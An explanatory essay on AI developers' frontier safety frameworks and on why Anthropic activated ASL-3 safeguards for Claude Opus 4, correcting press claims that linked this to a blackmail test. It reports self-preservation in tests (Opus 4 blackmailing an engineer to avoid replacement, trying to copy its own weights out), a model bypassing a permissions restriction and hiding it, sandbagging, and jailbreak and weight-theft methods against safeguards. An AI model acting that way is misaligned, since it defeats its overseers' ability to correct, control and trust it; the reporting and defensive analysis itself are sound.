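# Why AI developers activate stronger safeguards, and how the public misreads the reasons

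## What safeguards developers activate, and what triggers them

In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model had carried. The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* that the company was treating the model as safety-critical after tests had revealed "troubling behavior", including blackmail. But Anthropic said it added the safeguards because the model might be able to help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the company wanted protections in place before it knew whether the model needed them.

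Those protections came out of a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. "Frontier" models are the most capable of their day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. METR has counted twelve developers with a framework. Anthropic's was at version 2.2 at the time, so the count dates from between May 2025 and February 2026.

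Anthropic (2026) explains that if a model exceeds a given level of ability, the developer should bring in stricter safeguards. Writing this condition down early lets a company prepare for dangers that its present models do not pose. It also gives staff a reason to finish the safeguards, since the model's launch depends on them.

### From threat to safeguard

A developer reasons in a fixed order, starting with a threat, meaning a specific way a model could contribute to severe harm. It then describes the capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which that threat becomes serious. Staff and outside experts then run evaluations, which test the model on related tasks. People with the authority to decide weigh the results and determine whether the model is below the threshold, has crossed it, or is too close for anyone to rule out a crossing. A safeguard trigger is a finding or judgement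 that brings a set of safeguards into force.

Developers use two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get a model to do, through filters on questions and answers, monitoring, and restricted access. Security safeguards stop people from stealing the model or using it without permission. They mainly protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

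OpenAI went through the whole sequence in public in August 2026 with Astra, a model still in development. The threat was large-scale cyberattack. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the threshold as the ability to find zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general instruction. Internal evaluations over a few days showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had this ability. It then strengthened protection of the model's weights, moved testing into isolated environments, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work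 with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed that version as the current one after updating its policy page on 2 December. It contains four thresholds:

- **Non-novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
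- **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model can stand in for the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, without whom even a well-funded team could not develop such a weapon.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** AI systems have enough access, enough trust and enough capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. ("Misaligned" describes a model whose aims or conduct depart from what its developers intended.)
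- **Automated research.** AI can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields that bear on international security, AI itself being the one Anthropic measures for now.

This list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI's framework has one. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. For non-novel weapons, it plans to maintain or improve the safeguards it calls ASL-3.

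That label causes much confusion, partly because its meaning has changed. In the first version of the policy, from 2023, an AI Safety Level (ASL) could describe either a model or the safeguards around it, so "an ASL-3 model" was correct usage. Version 2.0, in October 2024, restricted the term to groups of safeguards and introduced a separate term, Capability Threshold, for the level of danger. Claude Opus 4 came out under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which kept this distinction. Under that version, the company could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds that the older ASL-2 safeguards sufficed, or if it had passed a threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards were ready.

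Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the levels from Anthropic's plans for the future. Earlier versions had tied each higher band of capability to a numbered level with its own required controls, though Anthropic had left ASL-4 and everything above it largely undefined. It now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for capabilities that nobody has yet seen. Instead, it describes the thresholds in words and recommends a strong argument that the risk is under control. Anthropic still uses the ASL name for the safeguards that protect existing models. In its own terms, it has been wrong since October 2024 to say that "the model reached ASL-3", because ASL-3 is a set of safeguards that the company applies when a model reaches a threshold.

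Some thresholds are not tied to a single model. Anthropic will treat its automated research threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. On 10 November 2026 the company disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the filing based this determination on what Anthropic expects from future models, while the system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, stated that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but a headline announcing that a particular Claude model had met the threshold would have been false.

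OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in three areas. It includes a danger among these areas only if the danger is plausible, measurable, new and severe, and its harm would be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI was still applying version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, when it announced in August 2026 that it would revise it, so later decisions may fall under a newer version.

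| Area | High | Critical | Safeguards required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and executes new attack strategies, without human direction | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
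| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Security controls |

The High level mostly governs release, while the Critical level also governs development. At Critical, the framework calls for a halt to further development in all three areas until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees both.

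Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from what the company calls Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections. The remaining steps, according to the company's page *The Frontier Safety Framework*, are to test for those levels throughout a model's life and to have a mitigation plan ready for when a model reaches one. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) widened the set of dangers in the third version. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026 and still the latest on the company's list in July, merged two of them, misalignment and the automation of machine-learning research. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rates the update an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Much the same is true of the other two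 companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, though the policy provides for outside review in some circumstances.

### Capabilities, behavioural findings and incidents

Most misreadings begin in a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. These reports are long and present quite different kinds of results together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, runs to about 245 pages and contains three kinds of results that are easy to confuse.

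One possible trigger is a capability, meaning something the model can do. Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Another is a behavioural finding, a test result about what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives people or cheats on its tasks. Overall, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by essentially all available measures". The last is an incident, in which a model acts outside the limits set for it, in testing or in use. The model's system card describes a few problematic actions by early internal versions, and one of its case studies describes a model that got around a permissions restriction and covered up how it had done so.

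A reporter could connect any of these to the limited release. Anthropic attributes the decision largely to the cybersecurity capabilities, and adds in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require limiting the release.

The categories overlap at the edges. A model that breaks out of a test environment has shown both an ability and a tendency, so evaluators may count the event under both. The blackmail by Claude Opus 4 is easier to classify. *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it*, from Fox Business, describes a test set at a fictional company where fabricated emails gave the model its leverage, so the blackmail was a behavioural finding.

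In all three frameworks, the usual trigger is a capability. Each framework also addresses misaligned behaviour, mostly at a later step than the trigger, so correcting the blackmail story by claiming that the frameworks deal only with misuse by people is also wrong.

Anthropic's policy goes furthest, with a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The threshold depends on what the systems could do and how much access they have, so it can apply even if no one has caught a model misbehaving. Behavioural evidence matters afterwards, when the company argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The policy suggests that one way to support this argument is with evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long chapter on this danger, with separate claims about known misalignment and misalignment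 the company may have missed. The older rules already covered misalignment more narrowly. Anthropic explained in February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, that if a model crossed one of its research-automation thresholds, the company would have to set out the most pressing risks from misaligned models and how it had reduced them.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, because a model skilled at hacking might get past the monitoring and isolation on which every other safeguard relies. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that no other area has this requirement, and finds the safeguards OpenAI sketches inadequate. OpenAI also considers behaviour in its Research Categories, which cover dangers it studies without having set full thresholds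 for them. If a model tends to underperform deliberately on tests, evaluators must find a way around that or assume a cautious upper estimate of its ability. If a model at High or Critical tends to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must also show that they are sufficient despite that tendency.

None of Anthropic's four thresholds or OpenAI's High and Critical levels is defined by an incident having occurred. OpenAI addresses the handling of serious incidents in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. The framework covers detection, investigation and outside reporting in a section separate from its risk tiers.

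A company can still tighten its safeguards because of an incident, even when no threshold is involved. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026 after an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet. Astra had no part in the intrusion. The company described the incident and the Astra evaluations as separate developments, but it discussed them in the same announcement, and some of the measures it announced respond to both.

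Anyone explaining why a developer activated stronger safeguards needs to find out which danger the developer had in mind, which safeguards it activated, and what they can stop. They also need to know whether the developer had established that the model crossed a threshold or was unable to rule that out, whether its framework required the step or the company chose it, and whether an incident played any part.

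## Finding which danger set off the safeguards on Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and put only Opus 4 under ASL-3. It also published a short activation notice, a 25-page report on the new safeguards, and a system card of about 120 pages on its tests of both models. Anthropic wrote the notice and the report to explain the ASL-3 decision, so they are the best sources for its reason. The system card contains the evidence for that reason, but also much that had no bearing on the decision, including the staged test in which Opus 4 attempted blackmail.

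### The reason Anthropic gave

Anthropic confirmed in its activation notice that it was guarding against CBRN misuse before it knew whether the model needed these protections. It added that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard when unsure, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the threshold, called CBRN-3, as the point at which a model can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The worry was therefore about amateurs. State weapons programmes came under a separate, higher threshold, which Anthropic had added to its policy on 31 March 2025.

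The ASL-3 report also shows roughly when Anthropic decided to use stronger safeguards. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below CBRN-3 to be released in February 2025 under the older ASL-2 safeguards, but it had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. After that launch, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to find faults that would take a while to fix. So the company already intended to use ASL-3 before it had finished evaluating Opus 4. The tests on Opus 4 could still have shown that the extra protection was unnecessary, but they did not.

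### The evidence on biological weapons

Anthropic used two kinds of test. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model is safely below a threshold, while a high score on a rule-in test, which is much harder to pass, shows that the model has crossed it. In the system card, Anthropic reported that it could rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4 safeguards for Opus 4, but not the need for ASL-3.

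The test closest to the real danger was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a dangerous task with a model than without it. Few developers publish these trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic hired participants through two contractors and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. Other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide the information the model could provide. The consultancy Deloitte then graded the plans on the key steps.

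The control group scored 25% on average. People using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people using Opus 4 scored 63%. The uplift was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had tested in an earlier round, had an uplift of 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated rubric.

Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was thus under the lower line, which looks like a pass. Anthropic considered the result too close to count as one, and the arithmetic supports it. A score of 70% instead of 63% would have brought the model to 2.8. The groups were also small, and Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points either way on both scores. At the far ends of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3. (The upper line is a little odd. With the control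 group at 25%, a fivefold uplift would take a score of 125%. Anthropic also gave an alternative upper line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.)

The Decoder misreported this figure, writing that Opus 4 had raised participants' "success rate" by 2.5 times, "just below the ASL-3 threshold". The trial measured the quality of written plans, and Anthropic noted that all the participants hit critical failures, so nobody succeeded. The 2.8 line also applied only to this trial. The CBRN threshold describes what a model can do for an amateur, and Anthropic judged it on many results together. Someone who reads that Opus 4 scored below "the ASL-3 threshold" will wonder why it got ASL-3 safeguards, and may look for another reason.

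The other biological tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Line Anthropic used | Claude Opus 4 | Other Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules ASL-3 out; over 80% rules it in | 83% | Sonnet 4: 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | Sonnet 4: 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line | Sonnet 3.7 also above it |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | Sonnet 3.7: 18 of 33 |
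| Evading the checks of companies that sell DNA | A workable design that gets past several screening methods | Not met | None met it |
| Laboratory research questions | Human level on all four sets | Three of four | Sonnet 4 close to human level on three |

Opus 4 exceeded a rule-in threshold only on the first virology task, where its best score in five attempts was 83%. Anthropic could no longer learn much from the image questions, since Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons knowledge questions, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

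Deloitte also had staff with biosecurity experience red-team the models, spending three days trying to get dangerous help out of them. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a biological weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding in practice. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Sonnet 4 had improved too, but Deloitte's testers placed it close to Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic left it under ASL-2.

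Anthropic acknowledged that it is uncertain how well any of this evidence predicts a real attack. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published that September, calls written trials imperfect proxies, because an attacker also needs materials, persistence and laboratory skill. The company had run a small laboratory trial in 2024 with eight people and basic protocols, and saw no sign that Claude helped. But the internet-only participants also did surprisingly well, which suggested that a lack of laboratory skill might hold amateurs back less than many experts had assumed. Anthropic was also helping to fund a larger laboratory study. The evidence justifies doubt about whether Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it does not support the claim that the model could help an amateur build a weapon.

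The term "CBRN" is also broader than the published evidence. Anthropic ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests of its own. It relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes for chemical risks, and on evaluations by the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic does not publish the results of the nuclear and radiological evaluations. It says the filters it switched on for Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons. "Biological weapons" is therefore the most accurate short answer to which danger led to the safeguards, though the threshold is worded more broadly.

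### The blackmail test

The system card describes the blackmail on page 27, in a section headed "Alignment assessment". The uplift trial appears about 65 pages later, in a section on the company's scaling policy.

Anthropic set the model up as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that it would soon be taken offline and replaced by a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. Anthropic also used the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before it starts work, to tell the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

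Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared Opus 4's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic did not give the figure. Earlier Claude models had also attempted blackmail in a noticeable share of runs, but less often.

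Opus 4 generally preferred milder methods than blackmail, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. To produce the blackmail, Anthropic designed a scenario in which the model could only blackmail someone or accept its replacement. It chose blackmail in 84% of runs, but that figure does not estimate how often the model would threaten anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic described extreme actions of this kind as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model and saw no sign of them in ordinary contexts.

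Some headlines left out those conditions. Shibu (2025), in *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, aimed the prediction at the reader and mentioned the two choices and the 84% figure only below the headline. thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, complained that people were receiving the finding "wildly out of context" and argued that the behaviour was nearly impossible to trigger without trying. Several commenters under Slashdot's *Anthropic's New AI Model Turns To Blackmail* instead dismissed the test as rigged or as marketing. The test was still informative despite the rigged choice, because it showed that the model could choose blackmail at a high rate when its instructions pointed it towards its goals and it had no acceptable way to pursue them.

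Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, described a follow-up in which Anthropic tested 16 models and stressed that the behaviour was not limited to its own. Fortune (2025) covered the same work in June and repeated that the original experiment was "highly engineered".

Anthropic concluded that all its alignment findings for Opus 4, including blackmail, were concerning but did not "constitute a major new risk". It judged the model's overall tendency to misbehave comparable to that of earlier models. It added that the risk might rise somewhat because Opus 4 was more capable and people would probably give it more powerful tools.

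### Whether the blackmail played any part

In the system card, Anthropic attributes the decision to three weapons-related findings: stronger performance on virus acquisition tasks, more worrying red-teaming sessions and better use of tools. The ASL-3 report does not mention blackmail. Under a set process, one team tested the model's capabilities and wrote a report. A second team, called Alignment Stress Testing, looked for weaknesses in that report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then chose the safeguards. Despite what its name might suggest, the second team was not reviewing misbehaviour at this stage.

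Blackmail also could not trigger ASL-3 under Anthropic's policy at the time. The policy set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for autonomous AI research, and neither depended on how a model tended to behave. Under the research threshold, a model that could do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher would have needed ASL-3 security, whatever it knew about viruses. Opus 4 did not meet this threshold. In an internal survey, all the researchers agreed that it could not do such work on its own.

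Another clue is whether the safeguards would have addressed the supposed danger. Anthropic wrote that the new limits on use "do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN". A filter for requests for help with biological weapons would not block an email threatening to expose an affair, so these measures would have been a strange choice if Anthropic had wanted to stop the blackmail.

The security half of ASL-3 is a harder case, because better protection of the weights could help against an escaping model as well as against thieves. The Decoder listed "escape attempts" among the troubling behaviours, and in a few extreme fictional scenarios Opus 4 did try to copy its own weights to an outside server. Anthropic was not acutely worried, partly because it believed its security would stop a model of this ability. Any protection against escape was a side benefit, because the threats Anthropic listed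 when it designed the controls were all human: activist and criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, less sophisticated insiders and untargeted state hacking.

Anthropic addressed the misbehaviour through training. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic traced most of Apollo's findings to the early model's readiness to obey harmful system prompts. It ran several more rounds of training and restored a dataset it had accidentally left out. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model, but believed from similar tests that the model's behaviour was now roughly in line with that of other models in use.

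Sonnet 4, which stayed under ASL-2, did worse than Opus 4 on the biological tests, which fits the weapons explanation. But it also behaved better than Opus 4 on the tests Anthropic ran on it, which fits the mistaken explanation equally well. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't settle the matter neatly, though Anthropic's stated reasons for leaving Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 concern only its capabilities.

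All of this is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders did not see its internal discussions. But its documents are consistent with one another and with the policy then in force, and the safeguards suit the danger the company named. I know of no public evidence that the blackmail influenced the decision to activate them.

### How news reports connected the two

Several outlets reported only the weapons reason. NBC DFW, a Texas station carrying a CNBC story, quoted Anthropic's purpose, "to limit the risk of Claude being misused specifically for" CBRN weapons, and added that the company was acting as a precaution. Perrigo interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, for TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He reported Kaplan's claim that the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons, then wrote, "Accordingly, Claude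 Opus 4 is being released under stricter safety measures". Kaplan told him that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Neither story mentions blackmail. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, gave the same reason five days after the release.

Kaplan's most vivid remark went further than the system card. He told TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". The quotation does not mention that every participant in the uplift trial had hit critical failures.

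Other reporters covered both the blackmail and the safeguards but kept them separate. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* has a headline about behaviour, but its text says the Level 3 ranking was "largely about" weapons and that the model "also exhibited other troubling behaviors". "Largely" leaves slightly more room for other causes than Anthropic's documents do. In Fortune, Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, put the blackmail and the safeguards under separate headings and used no causal words to link them. The Stack quoted the biological findings closely and introduced the blackmail as the part "grabbing more headlines". IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* (2025) did not mention ASL-3, but reported Anthropic's view that the behaviour posed no new risk.

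The mistaken versions depend on a few connecting words. The Decoder's opening sentence links the safeguards to the "troubling behavior" with the word "after", which may only indicate timing, but most readers will take it to mean cause. Pastor, in *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, made the causal claim explicit. After describing the blackmail, he wrote, "In response, Anthropic reinforced safeguards and activated ASL-3 protocols". He then described biological weapons as something the company was "also" evaluating, which made the actual reason for the safeguards look like a separate project.

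BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) refers to "unusual behaviors that led it to trigger the highest security protections". Its example is that the model might help people make bioweapons, which is a capability, not a behaviour. The article later also reverses cause and effect, speculating that the safeguards might drive Claude to report wrongdoing to the authorities. Anthropic had seen that tendency in older models, before ASL-3 was in use.

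TechCrunch also linked the model's behaviour to the safeguards, and other sites drew on its report. Slashdot copied the account of the blackmail test but left out the paragraph containing the link, so it did not spread the error. BGR credited TechCrunch for the test and TIME for the weapons story, and merged the two. BGR and Pastor both quote the same phrase about systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse", which suggests a common source, although neither names one. Pastor also quoted Kaplan's weapons explanation from TIME's interview, a few lines below the sentence that contradicts it.

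None of the articles by The Decoder, BGR and Pastor carries a correction. BGR did report that Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, had deleted a post making a different claim, that the model would contact the press or regulators about serious wrongdoing. He deleted it because people were taking it out of context. Anthropic had made no error about ASL-3 to correct. It revised the system card in July and September 2025, and its list of changes includes nothing about the safeguards decision or the blackmail. The September article on biological risk restated the reason for ASL-3 without mentioning the press accounts.

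### How the error arose

A reporter on a deadline who read the abstract of Anthropic's system card and then the card's most striking findings could reasonably conclude that those findings had led to the ASL-3 decision. The abstract lists the tests in the card, ending with the alignment assessment and a study of the model's welfare. The next sentence begins "Informed by the testing described here" and announces the decision. The passage that rules out that conclusion is on pages 9 and 10.

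The word "safety" added to the confusion because it had more than one meaning. In ASL, which stands for AI Safety Level, it means keeping dangerous help away from people who would misuse it. Reporters also called the system card a "safety report" and the people who staged the blackmail "safety testers", where the word also includes the model's own conduct. Using the same word for both makes the claim that safety tests led to safety measures sound obviously true.

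An outdated definition of ASL-3 may have contributed to the mistake. Pastor's article defines ASL-3 as a class of systems that raise the risk of catastrophic misuse "or show low-level autonomous behavior". A model that resorts to blackmail on its own initiative might seem to fit that definition, but Anthropic had stopped using ASL-3 as a category of model in October 2024. Axios and Fortune also used the term that way, though they didn't draw the wrong conclusion.

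The blackmail also made a better story, because it had a villain, a victim and a percentage. The company activated the safeguards because it could not rule out a weapons risk, which was harder to dramatize.

The mistaken articles got most of their facts right. The Decoder gave the correct blackmail rate and the condition attached to it, and its second paragraph describes the safeguards as a way to block help with CBRN weapons. TechCrunch's account, as Slashdot reproduced it, explained that Anthropic had built the scenario to make blackmail a last resort. Nolan and Axios both reported Apollo's advice against releasing the early version, which was arguably the most serious behavioural finding. These stories need only one sentence changed, to say that Anthropic strengthened the safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help amateurs make biological weapons, and that it reported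 the blackmail from a separate set of tests.

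## Checking what the safeguards can and cannot stop

A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons would not have kept Claude Opus 4 from threatening an engineer. Readers can test other stories about why a developer tightened its safeguards in the same way, by asking whether the new safeguards would have had any effect on the alarming finding that supposedly caused the decision. If not, the explanation is probably wrong.

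An explanation that doesn't match what the safeguards can stop is only probably wrong, because a company can choose a poor remedy or respond to bad publicity with whatever measure it has ready. But the frameworks tie safeguards to particular threats, so a complete mismatch counts heavily against the explanation. Applying this test requires some knowledge of what the safeguards do, which readers can't get from a label such as "ASL-3".

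### The ASL-3 limits on use

The main deployment safeguard on Opus 4 was a set of classifiers. These are separate AI models that scan what the user types and what Claude writes, and cut off the answer if it falls into a narrow class of weapons content. To build them, Anthropic wrote rules that classed uses as prohibited, sensitive but possibly legitimate, or clearly harmless. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them.

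Anthropic expected that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make progress on a weapon. It therefore concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. It did not try to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide single facts that anyone can look up. So a user who gets one forbidden-sounding answer from Claude has not shown that the safeguards failed at their purpose.

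Other measures deal with what gets through. Slower, more accurate classifiers review past conversations, which is too late to block an answer but can reveal a jailbreak in use. Outside firms watch public forums and black markets. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also describes a bug bounty that pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. Once Anthropic knows of one, it generates many variations and retrains the classifiers on them, often within one to ten days. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attackers, retraining on the first half cut the success rate of the second half from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the share of questions wrongly blocked in one advanced biology set from 17.9% to 21.5%.

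Anthropic predicted that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days. In a public challenge against an earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them got through all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Such classifiers are a real obstacle to someone who needs weeks of reliable help, but they are much less likely to stop someone who needs a single answer.

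### What the classifiers cost, and how they have changed

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original research version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The successor, which Anthropic described in January 2026, adds about 1% to computing costs. It starts with a check on the model's internal activity that takes very little computing, and sends only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier.

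*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new system, run alongside real traffic for a month, would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Comparing this with the original system's 0.38% slightly overstates the improvement, because an intermediate version had already cut refusals to 0.073%. The reduction in cost is much clearer.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate designs, using automated tools and much effort. The lack of one in the final design's results may therefore partly reflect who was attacking it.

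Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026. The model's classifiers cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It deliberately blocked many probably harmless requests to leave what its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones.

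That margin hindered users in the sciences most. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards on. Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a less capable model by about 85%. In September, the company told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters with Fable 5.1.

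Closing a gap in a safeguard can cause more false alarms. After researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that method in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

### Protecting the weights

Classifiers offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights. The security half of ASL-3 is meant to prevent theft with more than 100 controls, many of them standard at careful companies. For example, staff laptops run only approved software. An employee who needs access to the weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

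A less common control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It takes advantage of the fact that the weights are an enormous file. Suppose, with round numbers that are not Anthropic's, that they take up one terabyte, which is 8 million megabits, and that an intruder can send out 10,000 megabits per second. The time needed is the size divided by the speed:

- **Without a cap:** 8,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.
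- **With a cap of 10 megabits per second:** 8,000,000 ÷ 10 = 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days.

The cap gives security staff nine days to notice the theft instead of 13 minutes. An intruder who used only a tenth of the allowance, to avoid standing out, would need about three months. But an intruder who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would finish in just over two days. Someone who found ten separate exits, each with its own cap, would finish in under a day. A cap also doesn't stop someone from walking out with the weights on a disk. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and said it hoped to lower them over time until undetected theft became very difficult.

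ASL-3 security is not meant to stop nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders in a policy revision of 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The only insiders the earlier wording explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones under a state's control.

### OpenAI's safeguards for High cyber capability

Cybersecurity safeguards need a different design because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. Someone testing their own company's network asks the same questions as someone trying to break into it. OpenAI faced this problem in February 2026 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

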